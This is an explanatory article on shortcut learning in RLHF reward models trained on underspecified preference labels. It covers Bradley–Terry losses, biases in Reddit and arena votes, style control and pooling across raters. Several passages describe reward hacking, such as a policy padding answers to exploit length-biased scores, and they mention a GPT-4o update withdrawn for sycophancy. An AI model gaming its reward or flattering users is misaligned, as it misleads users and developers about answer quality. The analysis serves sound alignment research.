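# Shortcut learning in reward models trained on underspecified human preference labels

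## Reward models, preference labels and shortcuts

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Companies that build chatbots train it on human comparisons. People mark which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and training adjusts the network until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers. The companies then use those numbers to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

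As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers work from comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But a comparison records which answer was preferred and seldom records why, so a reward model can reach respectable accuracy by scoring something that merely accompanies good answers, such as their length. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning.

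### A kettle, two answers and five voters

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get limescale out of a kettle. The short answer, about thirty words long, is to half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil it, leave it for an hour, then empty and rinse it. The long answer, about three hundred words, opens with a friendly line, gives the vinegar method and another using citric acid, explains how to slow the scale's return, and warns against mixing vinegar with bleach because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. It also wrongly describes limescale, which is mostly calcium carbonate, as a kind of rust.

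Five people vote, and each of them has a different criterion, a respect in which to compare the answers.

| Criterion | Vote | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Short | The long answer is wrong about rust |
| Completeness | Long | It has a second method and advice on prevention |
| Tone | Long | It opens in a friendly way |
| Readability | Short | A person can follow it while holding the kettle |
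| Safety | Long | It warns about bleach |

When five people vote on two answers to a question and the long answer wins by three votes to two, the dataset keeps only the question, the two answers and the winner. This record is a preference pair, and its label is underspecified because it does not include the criterion behind the choice. The record would be the same if all five voters had chosen the long answer for its friendly opening.

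The kettle example is invented, but real pairs resemble it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why raters disagree, describes a user who asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

### From a vote to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the pipeline for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them written instructions. For each of about 33,000 prompts (the text a user types in), a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied 6 to 36 pairs.

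Other projects show labelers two answers and ask them to rate their preference. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties, and then reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert cautions that "chosen", the usual name for the winner, means only that it was better than the other answer shown, and both may be wrong. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Many teams now replace some or all human labels with labels from AI systems, in proportions that outsiders do not know.

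To get from pairs to scores, developers mostly rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large gap gives a value close to 1. Chess ratings work on the same principle, a comparison that Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017): the difference in two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. In a reward model the network supplies r, and training adjusts its weights to make this loss small on average over all pairs:

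loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the network scores the long kettle answer 1.2 and the short one 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted probability that the long answer wins is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The long answer did win, so the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. Had the short answer won, the loss would have been −ln 0.31 = 1.17. A training step on the real label raises the long answer's score and lowers the short one's. The size of the step is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.31. Once the gap reaches 3, the loss is down to 0.05 and the steps are very small. The probability and the loss depend only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores changes neither.

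The loss uses only the question, the two answers and which answer won. It doesn't include the rater's reasons, so the reward model learns whatever features of the text separate winners from losers. In their evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors flag invented facts, harmful advice and ignored instructions, but the loss doesn't use those labels. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert lists what a single score has to compress: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and the design of the voting screen.

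### From a score to a policy

The language model that developers train on the score is the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. A simpler procedure leaves the policy as it is. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

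Both procedures favor high-scoring answers, however the scores arise, and both apply the reward model to answers unlike those that people voted on. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as semi-adversarial, since the policy can raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. The KL penalty limits how far the policy strays but does not correct the score. If the kettle score rests mostly on length, the policy can raise it by padding the answer. Gaining reward through such a flaw, without giving better answers, is called reward hacking.

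### What a shortcut is

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but breaks down under harder test conditions, such as those of the real world. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind, so a routine test catches it. A shortcut passes that test and fails only when the new data differ systematically from the old.

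Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are each enough to sort these pictures correctly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People use shape, but a small standard network trained on the pictures learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the stars and moons around. Nothing in the training pictures could have shown that shape was the intended rule.

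Models can also use shortcuts on text. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which BERT, a widely used language model, had to pick the correct line of argument in a set of natural-language arguments. It could do better than chance by detecting the word "not", without understanding the argument.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply the definition to reward models. They divide the features of an answer into those that bear on what people want and those that only correlate with it in the training data, such as verbosity or an agreeable tone. The true reward depends only on the first group. If most of the winning answers in a dataset happen to agree with the user, a reward model can reduce its training loss by rewarding agreement, but it will then misrank pairs in which the better answer corrects the user. The sign of a shortcut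 is a large drop in accuracy on data where the correlation no longer holds.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynaCF* that longer chosen answers in a preference dataset do no harm if the model's ranking stays the same after surface differences are neutralised. The problem arises when the model's score depends on length, and one has to test the trained model for that. There is recent evidence that this dependence is common. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on many subsets of two human preference datasets and compared their behaviour on pairs inside and outside the training data. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple correlates of preference, including length and compliance with the request.

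The concept of a shortcut is harder to apply to preferences than to pictures, because the intended rule is less clear. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this rule is "in the eye of the beholder", but everyone would agree on it for the stars and moons, whereas the kettle example has five possible rules. If the standard is accuracy, the extra 270 words are a spurious feature, since they appear in the winning answer without making it better. If the standard is completeness, some of those words did make the answer better, though the word count itself still did not. Whether a feature is causal or spurious therefore depends on the standard, which the label does not specify.

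### Four problems that often pass for one

Disagreement among raters, labels that look wrong and reward models that fail on new data involve at least four different problems with different remedies, though researchers tend to call them all noise.

The simplest problem with preference labels is random error, as when a rater gets tired, misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person responds uniformly at random, however clear the difference between the options. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label. If slips are independent, they average out as more votes are collected. But not everything that looks like a slip averages out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026)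 argue that raters often answer without having any preference, or make one up on the spot from whatever is salient. In two datasets, they found that this inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Collecting more votes does not remove real disagreement. The accuracy voter and the safety voter both read the kettle answers carefully, and each would vote the same way again, so more votes would only measure the split between them more precisely. Zhang and colleagues looked at two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found that raters diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. In the samples of divergent pairs they read by hand, verbosity played a part in 38 and 44 per cent of cases, and errors in the answers in 14 and 24 per cent.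 The researchers agreed only moderately on these causes, so the shares are rough, but they would have to be very wrong for carelessness to explain most of the divergence.

Agreement rates alone cannot show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because their opinions differ. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. That rate would result if every pair had a true winner and each contractor independently mislabelled about 16 per cent of the pairs. It would also result if nobody made mistakes and opinion divided evenly on 55 per cent of the pairs. This ambiguity is a reason to be careful with published noise rates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise at 39 per cent in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, and at 48 per cent in SHP, which draws on forum votes. If all the noise in SHP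 were error, its labels would be hardly better than coin tosses. The paper observes that complex or ambiguous prompts elicit more disagreement, which suggests that its estimates include a good deal of genuine difference of opinion. The distinction matters in practice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, notes that it determines whether a model can learn a given source of variation.

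A label can also omit the reason for a preference. This can happen even when everyone agrees, though people easily mistake it for disagreement. If all five voters pick the long answer for different reasons, there is no error or dissent, but the label still leaves open what was good about the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking the same people again will not expose the problem, because each of them is consistent. Criteria can also change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A label that records only which of two answers was chosen does not show which instruction the rater was following.

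The last problem lies in the training set as a whole. Suppose that in a thousand pairs of answers to household questions, raters always prefer the more complete answer, and it is always the longer one. Even though every label is correct and every rater had the same reason, a rule that checks coverage and a rule that counts words rank all thousand pairs identically, so the loss does not distinguish them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. An underspecified label lacks a criterion, whereas an underspecified pipeline lacks the examples that would separate one rule from another. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls the consequence reward confusion, meaning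 that limited preference data do not distinguish the true reward function from incorrect alternatives.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that similarly accurate reward models can favour different answers. For each task and model size, they trained 25 models on the same preference data, changing only the random seeds of the two training stages. Accuracy on held-out data barely varied; for the largest models on a summarisation task, it averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

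D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call a structural failure, in which the spurious feature does improve prediction on the training data. That would happen in the kettle example if votes cast for different reasons were pooled and length then predicted the winner better than any single criterion. Every well-fitted reward model would then rely on length, whatever its seed, so comparing the models would not reveal the problem. Reward models seem to have both kinds of failure. Besides disagreements between models, Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all the models in a group shared, including high scores for a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

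Stating the criterion would clearly fix a label that omits its reason. It is less clear whether it would help with the thousand household questions, because a reward model that counts words would fit the votes equally well even if each one were marked "judged by completeness". The remaining questions are how missing reasons lead a reward model to a shortcut and whether stating the reasons is enough to prevent one.

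## How votes and ratings become training labels

Developers can hire people to compare answers or reuse judgements that people made for other reasons, such as upvotes on a forum. Either way, the choice between two answers depends partly on things other than their content, such as which one appeared higher on the page. Developers can remove some of these influences by choosing pairs carefully. Others, such as length and formatting, are features of the text itself, so a reward model can learn them.

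### From forum scores to a label

Users of Reddit, a discussion site, reply to posts with comments and vote each comment up or down. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford used these scores to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Researchers still use SHP, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes both training and test pairs from it.

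Raw scores favour early comments because more people see them. SHP therefore keeps a pair only when the comment with the higher score was posted later. That comment had less time to collect votes, so extra exposure time cannot explain its higher score. When the earlier comment has the higher score, nobody can tell whether readers preferred it or simply saw it more often. SHP also excludes comments by moderators and the post's author, and any comment with a score below 2.

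The dataset's documentation includes a sample pair, and a copy on the dataset host DagsHub preserves the raw scores and times. In the sample, a cooking forum user had ten pounds of raspberries and wanted to separate them into individual seeds.

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Suggests soaking them in an enzyme that cooks use on citrus fruit | Explains that raspberry stains fade, and hopes "she" gets nice photos of her dress |
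| Posted | Two seconds after B | Two seconds before A |
| Score | 340 | 166 |

Comment A was posted after comment B and has the higher score, so the pair qualifies and gets the label 1, meaning that A won. If A had been posted two seconds before B, with the same words and the same votes, the pair would not be in the dataset.

The usual training loss ignores the margin, so a win by 340 to 166 counts the same as a win by 167 to 166. *VPO* (2024) proposes a training method that restores some of this information by using the scores to set a target probability. The winner's share of the points in the first case, 340 out of 506, would give a target of 0.67.

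Other information was missing from the scores to begin with. A score of 340 could come from 339 upvotes, or from 1,339 upvotes and 1,000 downvotes. The scores also don't show why people voted. Comment B does not answer the question, yet it received 165 more upvotes than downvotes, presumably because readers found it interesting or funny. Some of A's voters may have had similar reasons. The Stanford documentation says the label is meant to reflect helpfulness, but warns that the winner is not necessarily the more factual comment.

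The kinds of comments that voters prefer also seem to vary between forums. According to the same documentation, a model trained on all 18 forums predicts 65 to 80 per cent of the labels correctly, depending on the forum, and a model trained on cooking comments does poorly on comments about cars. Voters on the two subjects may prefer different things, although the change of subject would make prediction harder anyway.

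### Votes that come from being seen

The timing rule removes the simplest advantage of early comments, but they have others. Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, studied about 3.16 million comments in Reddit's mental health forums. They simulated votes arriving at a steady rate and falling at random on the comments that existed at the time. Early comments did well in the simulation because they had been there longer. In the real data, the first 30 per cent of comments under a post did even better than in the simulation. The likely reason is that Reddit shows high-scoring comments first, and readers pay most attention to the top of the page. When scores are tied, Reddit puts the earlier comment first.

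The researchers also had GPT-4 grade every comment on seven qualities, including relevance and empathy. Comments from the first half-hour got lower grades than those from the next half-hour, and the correlation between a comment's rank by votes and its average grade was only about 0.08. The votes could still have been informative, since voters may not have cared about the qualities GPT-4 graded.

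The effect of position is easier to isolate on Hacker News, where users vote on links. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) compares articles that entered the site's ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Which page they landed on depended on the competition at that moment. Articles that started on the front page ended up with 57 more upvotes on average than the others, after adjusting for time and day of submission.

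Earlier votes also influence later ones directly. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A positive rating from the researchers made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. Users tended to correct the researchers' negative ratings.

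The pattern was different on Reddit itself. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly gave new posts and comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and checked their scores four days later. Not counting the vote they had added, an upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11 per cent on average but did not significantly raise the average for comments. A downvote lowered the scores of comments by 37 per cent.

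The result for comments matters most because SHP consists of comments. Suppose two equally good comments would each have reached 100 points, but the earlier one gets a stray downvote at the start. If the average effect applied, it would finish with about 63 points. The later comment would then have the higher score and the pair would pass SHP's timing rule, so a chance downvote would have produced a label that looks reliable. Reddit scores are very uneven, so the average is only a rough guide to any single pair. The Stanford documentation acknowledges that people voting independently might not have produced the same labels.

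*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only about 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view.

Developers can use votes and accepted answers from question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange as labels. Any eligible user can vote on an answer, but only the person who asked can accept one, so acceptance shows what satisfied a single reader. Users can also offer reputation points, called bounties, for a good answer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses bounties as labels alongside story upvotes.

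These sites also display the author's reputation and badges next to each answer. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, estimated how much this affects votes. Authors with many badges may also write better answers, so the researchers used instrumental variables, a technique from economics. It relies on a variable that changes an author's reputation and is assumed to have no other effect on votes for the answer, which the data cannot confirm. They found that ordinary regression underestimated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. It overestimated the effect of earlier votes.

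### Closer matching

A stricter way to control for time is to compare only items posted at nearly the same moment. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (Hessel, Lee and Mimno, 2017) did this with pairs of captioned pictures on six Reddit forums. In the two busiest forums, the pictures in a pair were posted 15 seconds apart on average. A model given only the posting times did no better than chance at predicting which picture would be more popular, so the matching had controlled for time.

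The author's influence remained. A model given only the author's past activity on the forum predicted the winner 55 to 68 per cent of the time. In a forum about nail varnish, it did better than a model given the picture and caption. Well-known authors may get votes for being well known, or they may post better pictures, and the study could not separate these explanations.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) applied SHP's timing rule to short stories that Reddit users write in response to prompts. As safeguards, they also required each story to have at least 10 upvotes and the loser to have at least 25 per cent fewer than the winner. After this filtering, the longer story won in 65 per cent of pairs. They then discarded pairs to balance longer and shorter winners, which left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses both sets.

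To test whether the filtering was worth the lost data, they trained the same small model on less filtered versions of the dataset with at least nine times as many pairs. Without the timing rule, the model's accuracy on the balanced test set levelled off at 65 per cent. With the timing rule but no length balancing, it reached 70 per cent, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Both models did worse than the one trained on the fully filtered pairs.

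The labels do seem to contain something that applies beyond Reddit. A larger reward model, which matched 78 per cent of the test labels, scored 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers preferred the highest-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41 per cent of the time, a modest margin for the two extremes of 64 stories.

### Arenas and style control

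Chatbot arenas avoid many of the problems of forums. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a user types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The vote does not count if a model's identity is revealed during the conversation. Nobody sees earlier votes or the author's reputation, and both answers are new. But voters can still see which answer is longer and better formatted, and they are not asked to ignore this.

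The arena, now called Arena, uses the votes to rank models. It fits a Bradley–Terry model in which the strength β belongs to the chatbot, not to the individual answer. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and the regression uses the votes to estimate γ, the effect of that difference. For length, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum. For the kettle answers of 300 and 30 words, that gives 270/330, or 0.82. If γ for length were 0.25, the style term would be about 0.2, and the long answer would get about 55% of the votes if the two chatbots were equally strong. The leaderboard then ranks chatbots by β alone, as though they all wrote in the same style. In that paper's analysis, length had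 a larger effect than headers, bold text or lists.

According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025. *RSI Arena* applies the same method to its own two rounds of voting. The coefficient for bold text was clearly positive in one round (0.22) and close to zero in the other, though both estimates were imprecise. So a correction based on one group of voters and questions may not suit another.

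The effect on rankings varies too. *VisionArena* (2024) compares models that can read images. When it applied style control, some models fell sharply. Rankings for image captions changed a great deal, and this may be because voters have little except style to judge by when both captions are reasonable.

*What Wins a Vote* (2026), the largest recent analysis, examines 137,113 comparisons between 116 models from compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. Bold text was the formatting most strongly associated with winning. Its coefficient was 27 per cent when fitted alone and 19 per cent when fitted with headers, lists, emoji and code blocks. The coefficients for headers and lists fell by about 60 per cent in the joint analysis, because answers with one kind of formatting tend to have the others. Controlling for style significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the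 116 models.

These figures do not show that voters were wrong to prefer the longer or tidier answer. Part of the extra length in the kettle example is a warning about poisonous gas. If answers with such warnings are usually longer, the regression will count some of their appeal as an effect of length. Style control also adjusts only the chatbots' ratings, not the votes, so a reward model trained on an arena's votes is still trained on the original winners.

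### Response speed, unread answers and thumbs

Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe what else may influence votes in the French arena. By February 2026 the arena had collected more than 250,000 votes, mostly on questions in French. Users need no account, so it is easy to take part, but the operators know nothing about their age, profession or education. The arena attracts people who are already interested in AI, and many come through schools. Some type short questions to test the models rather than because they need the answer.

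The team says faster models may seem more fluent or reliable, whatever the quality of their answers. Some users may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers, and the opening of an answer can count for more than the rest. The team did not measure these possible influences. *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers compare suggested code, provides some evidence on speed. Adjusting for response time and length together hardly changed which models were in the top, middle and bottom groups. But programmers waiting for a line of code may react differently from people reading an essay.

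Besides votes, compar:IA collects reactions to individual messages, much like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ordinary chatbots. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but not what they would have thought of a different one. To obtain a preference pair, a developer has to find a lower-rated answer to the same question, probably from a different user with different standards. Developers can also train a model to predict the rating directly. In both cases, a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, that the user agreed with it or that it was flattering. OpenAI used such ratings to train an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025 because the model was too sycophantic.

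### Annotators with loose instructions

Researchers who recruit annotators can tell them what to judge, but many choose not to. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, observe that annotation protocols tend to "underspecify" the criteria, especially when the annotators are experts. Data collectors often feel it is not their place to tell experts what matters, and expect a reward model to learn the criteria from the experts' choices.

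There is a case for not giving raters a criterion. *Beauty in the Eye of AI* (2026) studied which of eight drawings of a network people found most attractive. The researchers told participants only to pick the one they liked most, because naming a criterion such as few crossing lines would have steered the choice. They collected 64,222 choices, which took under ten seconds each on average. The drawback is that researchers have to infer the reasons for the choices afterwards.

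Hou and colleagues tried to infer them for answers to scientific questions. They used two datasets in which annotators could consult the cited sources. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, covering 23 models. ResearchQA supplied 169 comparisons by annotators with doctoral-level expertise, all between the same two models. The team used a regression to estimate how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning, with the other features held constant. For each feature, the table shows how many percentage points that chance changes when the answer's lead over the other answer grows by one standard deviation.

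| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources cited | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | Not significant |

In both datasets, people preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but contained fewer citations. Penalising mismatches between citations and the reference list is sensible, since a citation with no entry in the list may be invented. Length made no clear difference in SciArena but was the largest influence in ResearchQA. ResearchQA compares only two models, and the regression does not include which one wrote each answer, so length may partly reflect other differences between them. Hou and colleagues stress that all these results are correlations.

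Four language models also judged the same pairs without being able to open the sources. Three favoured longer answers in both datasets. The exception was Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model.

In a further test on ResearchQA, the researchers altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text alone. They changed the publication years to future years or to wrong past years, scrambled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses between entries. Each change to the years or titles made all four judges less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the addresses reduced the preference by 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges.

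The judges therefore responded to damaged references, but they probably were not checking them. Every judge penalized wrong past years more than future years, although citing a paper from the future is the more obvious mistake. Hou and colleagues did not run this test on people.

### What careful pairing leaves in the data

A reward model's input does not include a comment's position on the page, its author's badges or how long a chatbot took to respond. These influences on votes and ratings are often correlated with features of the text, so they can bias the labels towards those features as well as adding noise. A comment that appears within minutes of a question is likely to be short, so an advantage for early comments is partly an advantage for short ones. If fast chatbots tend to write plainly, a preference for speed will look like a preference for plain writing.

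Pairing by time can also introduce its own pattern. In SHP the winner is never the earlier comment, so wording typical of later comments, such as a mention of what others have already said, helps predict the label. Length may be one such pattern in LitBench, where winners tended to be longer after the timing rule was applied, since long stories take more time to write. Fein and colleagues do not report how the lengths compared before that step, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

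Hiding authors' names and earlier votes, matching by time and balancing for length each deal with a known influence on votes. Tone, formatting and a confident opening remain possible influences unless someone balances for those too. The votes also don't include voters' reasons, which Fein and colleagues could only guess at by reading 50 LitBench pairs. They found that many winners had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, while many losers were dry or hard to follow but did not typically have bad grammar.

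## One score for raters with different reasons

Raters may judge by different criteria, but a standard reward model gives each answer only one number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that number measures. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's income, the instructions they were following, or even the day of the week.

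### What the pooled score measures

Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on votes with hidden context ranks answers the same way, by the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally many for every pair of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

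The reason lies in where training stops. At the lowest point of the Bradley–Terry loss, every answer a satisfies this condition:

sum over other answers c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over other answers c of P(a preferred to c)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets every other answer once. The right side is the number a would actually get, on average, from the pooled raters. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so answers with more actual wins must have higher scores. But the condition only fixes each answer's total, so the model can still get particular pairs wrong.

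An example from the paper's appendix shows what can go wrong. It has three answers, labelled here as specialist, plain and vague.

| Answer | Worth to raters | Average worth | Average share of votes against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% |
| Plain | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| Vague | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% |

The specialist answer has the highest average worth, and 60 per cent of raters prefer it to either alternative. The plain answer gets 40 per cent of the votes against the specialist one but 90 per cent against the vague one, so its average vote share is higher and the reward model ranks it first. Solving the condition above gives scores of about 1.17 for the plain answer, 1.03 for the specialist one and 0 for the vague one. The model therefore predicts that the specialist answer gets 46 per cent of the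 votes against the plain one, when it actually gets 60.

Borda count goes wrong here because it does not account for how much people care. It is equivalent to averaging an answer's position in each rater's ranking, so first place counts the same whether the answer is worth 10 to that rater or 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a few lines of reading but deprives the minority of information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring intensity can also protect people, since catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences would be dangerous.

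More votes of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to every rater, while B is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the other half. B is better on average, but the vote is evenly split. If B were worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the other half, it would be worse on average, and the vote would still be evenly split. No method that uses only the votes can tell these cases apart.

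Pooling generally preserves the ranking by average worth if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to the worth of every answer. This assumption describes careless mistakes reasonably well. It fits differences in criteria less well, because a rater who cares about safety reacts to some answers much more than to others.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat the pooled score as the preferences of a "mythical" user and examine how much average worth real users could lose when a policy maximises it. In their model, an answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and people usually but not always vote for the answer they value more. If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of cases, and each person votes once, no training method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average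 worth. As people become more consistent, the worst case for standard RLHF becomes at least about twice as bad as for the best method, and limiting how far the policy may move from its starting model can make it far worse. These results are for the least favourable population, so typical losses may be much smaller.

The theorem is also an idealisation. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates it for rankings of chatbots and warns that it may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others. Preference datasets are more uneven than that, since most answers are compared only with one or a few others written for the same question. When a question has two answers, each answer's Borda count is its share of the vote. To score new answers, a reward model has to find features that predict votes across many questions, and pooling affects which features do this best.

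### Why pooling favours a shared correlate

Suppose a large crowd is split equally among the five types of kettle voter, each of whom judges by one criterion: accuracy, completeness, tone, readability or safety. Each person always picks the answer that is better by their own criterion. Across pairs of answers, the differences in these five attributes are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the difference in length has a correlation of 0.4 with each of them. The task is to predict a randomly chosen person's vote.

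| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Any single attribute | 60.0% | 1/5 × 100% + 4/5 × 50% |
| Length | 63.1% | 1/2 + arcsin(0.4)/π |
| Majority of all five attributes | 68.75% | 3/8 × 100% + 5/8 × 50% |
| The voter's own criterion, if recorded | 100% | The attribute decides the vote |

A model that measures accuracy perfectly predicts every vote cast by people who judge on accuracy, but it does no better than chance on the other four-fifths of the crowd. Length is a mediocre predictor for every kind of voter, with the longer answer winning 63.1 per cent of each group's votes. This figure follows from the fact that two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

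The majority rule predicts a given voter's choice correctly 68.75 per cent of the time. The other four criteria split two against two with probability 6/16, or 3/8, and this voter's criterion then decides the majority, so the prediction is right. Otherwise the other four settle the majority, and the prediction is right half the time. No method can do better without knowing which voter's criterion applies, because that is the only remaining uncertainty.

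If a model measures all five attributes perfectly, length adds nothing, because it predicts votes only through its correlation with those attributes. The example therefore shows that pooling encourages a model to rely on length but doesn't make this necessary.

Length is still an attractive shortcut, because a model has to read three of the five attributes perfectly before it does better than counting words, which gets 63.1 per cent. A model that reads two perfectly gets only 60 per cent, because it has to guess whenever they favour different answers. With three it gets 65 per cent. A reward model also cannot apply the majority rule exactly. It scores each answer separately, which always produces a consistent ranking, whereas majorities can be inconsistent. For example, A can beat B on most criteria, B beat C, and C beat A. If the model adds up the five attributes, its accuracy is 64.8 per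 cent, only 1.7 points better than length.

That small advantage disappears if the model's estimates of the attributes are slightly unreliable. Suppose each estimate has a correlation of r with the true value, with independent errors. The sum of the estimates then predicts votes better than length only if r is above 0.89. Factual accuracy is hard to judge that well, while length can be measured exactly. Recording each rater's criterion lowers the threshold to 0.4, because the model then needs to estimate only the relevant attribute.

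The result depends on the assumed correlation of 0.4 for length. Length beats a single attribute only if this correlation is above 0.31, and the correlation cannot exceed 0.45 with five independent attributes. The example also doesn't show whether a network would learn the shortcut in practice, which depends on how training proceeds.

### Evidence that reasons differ

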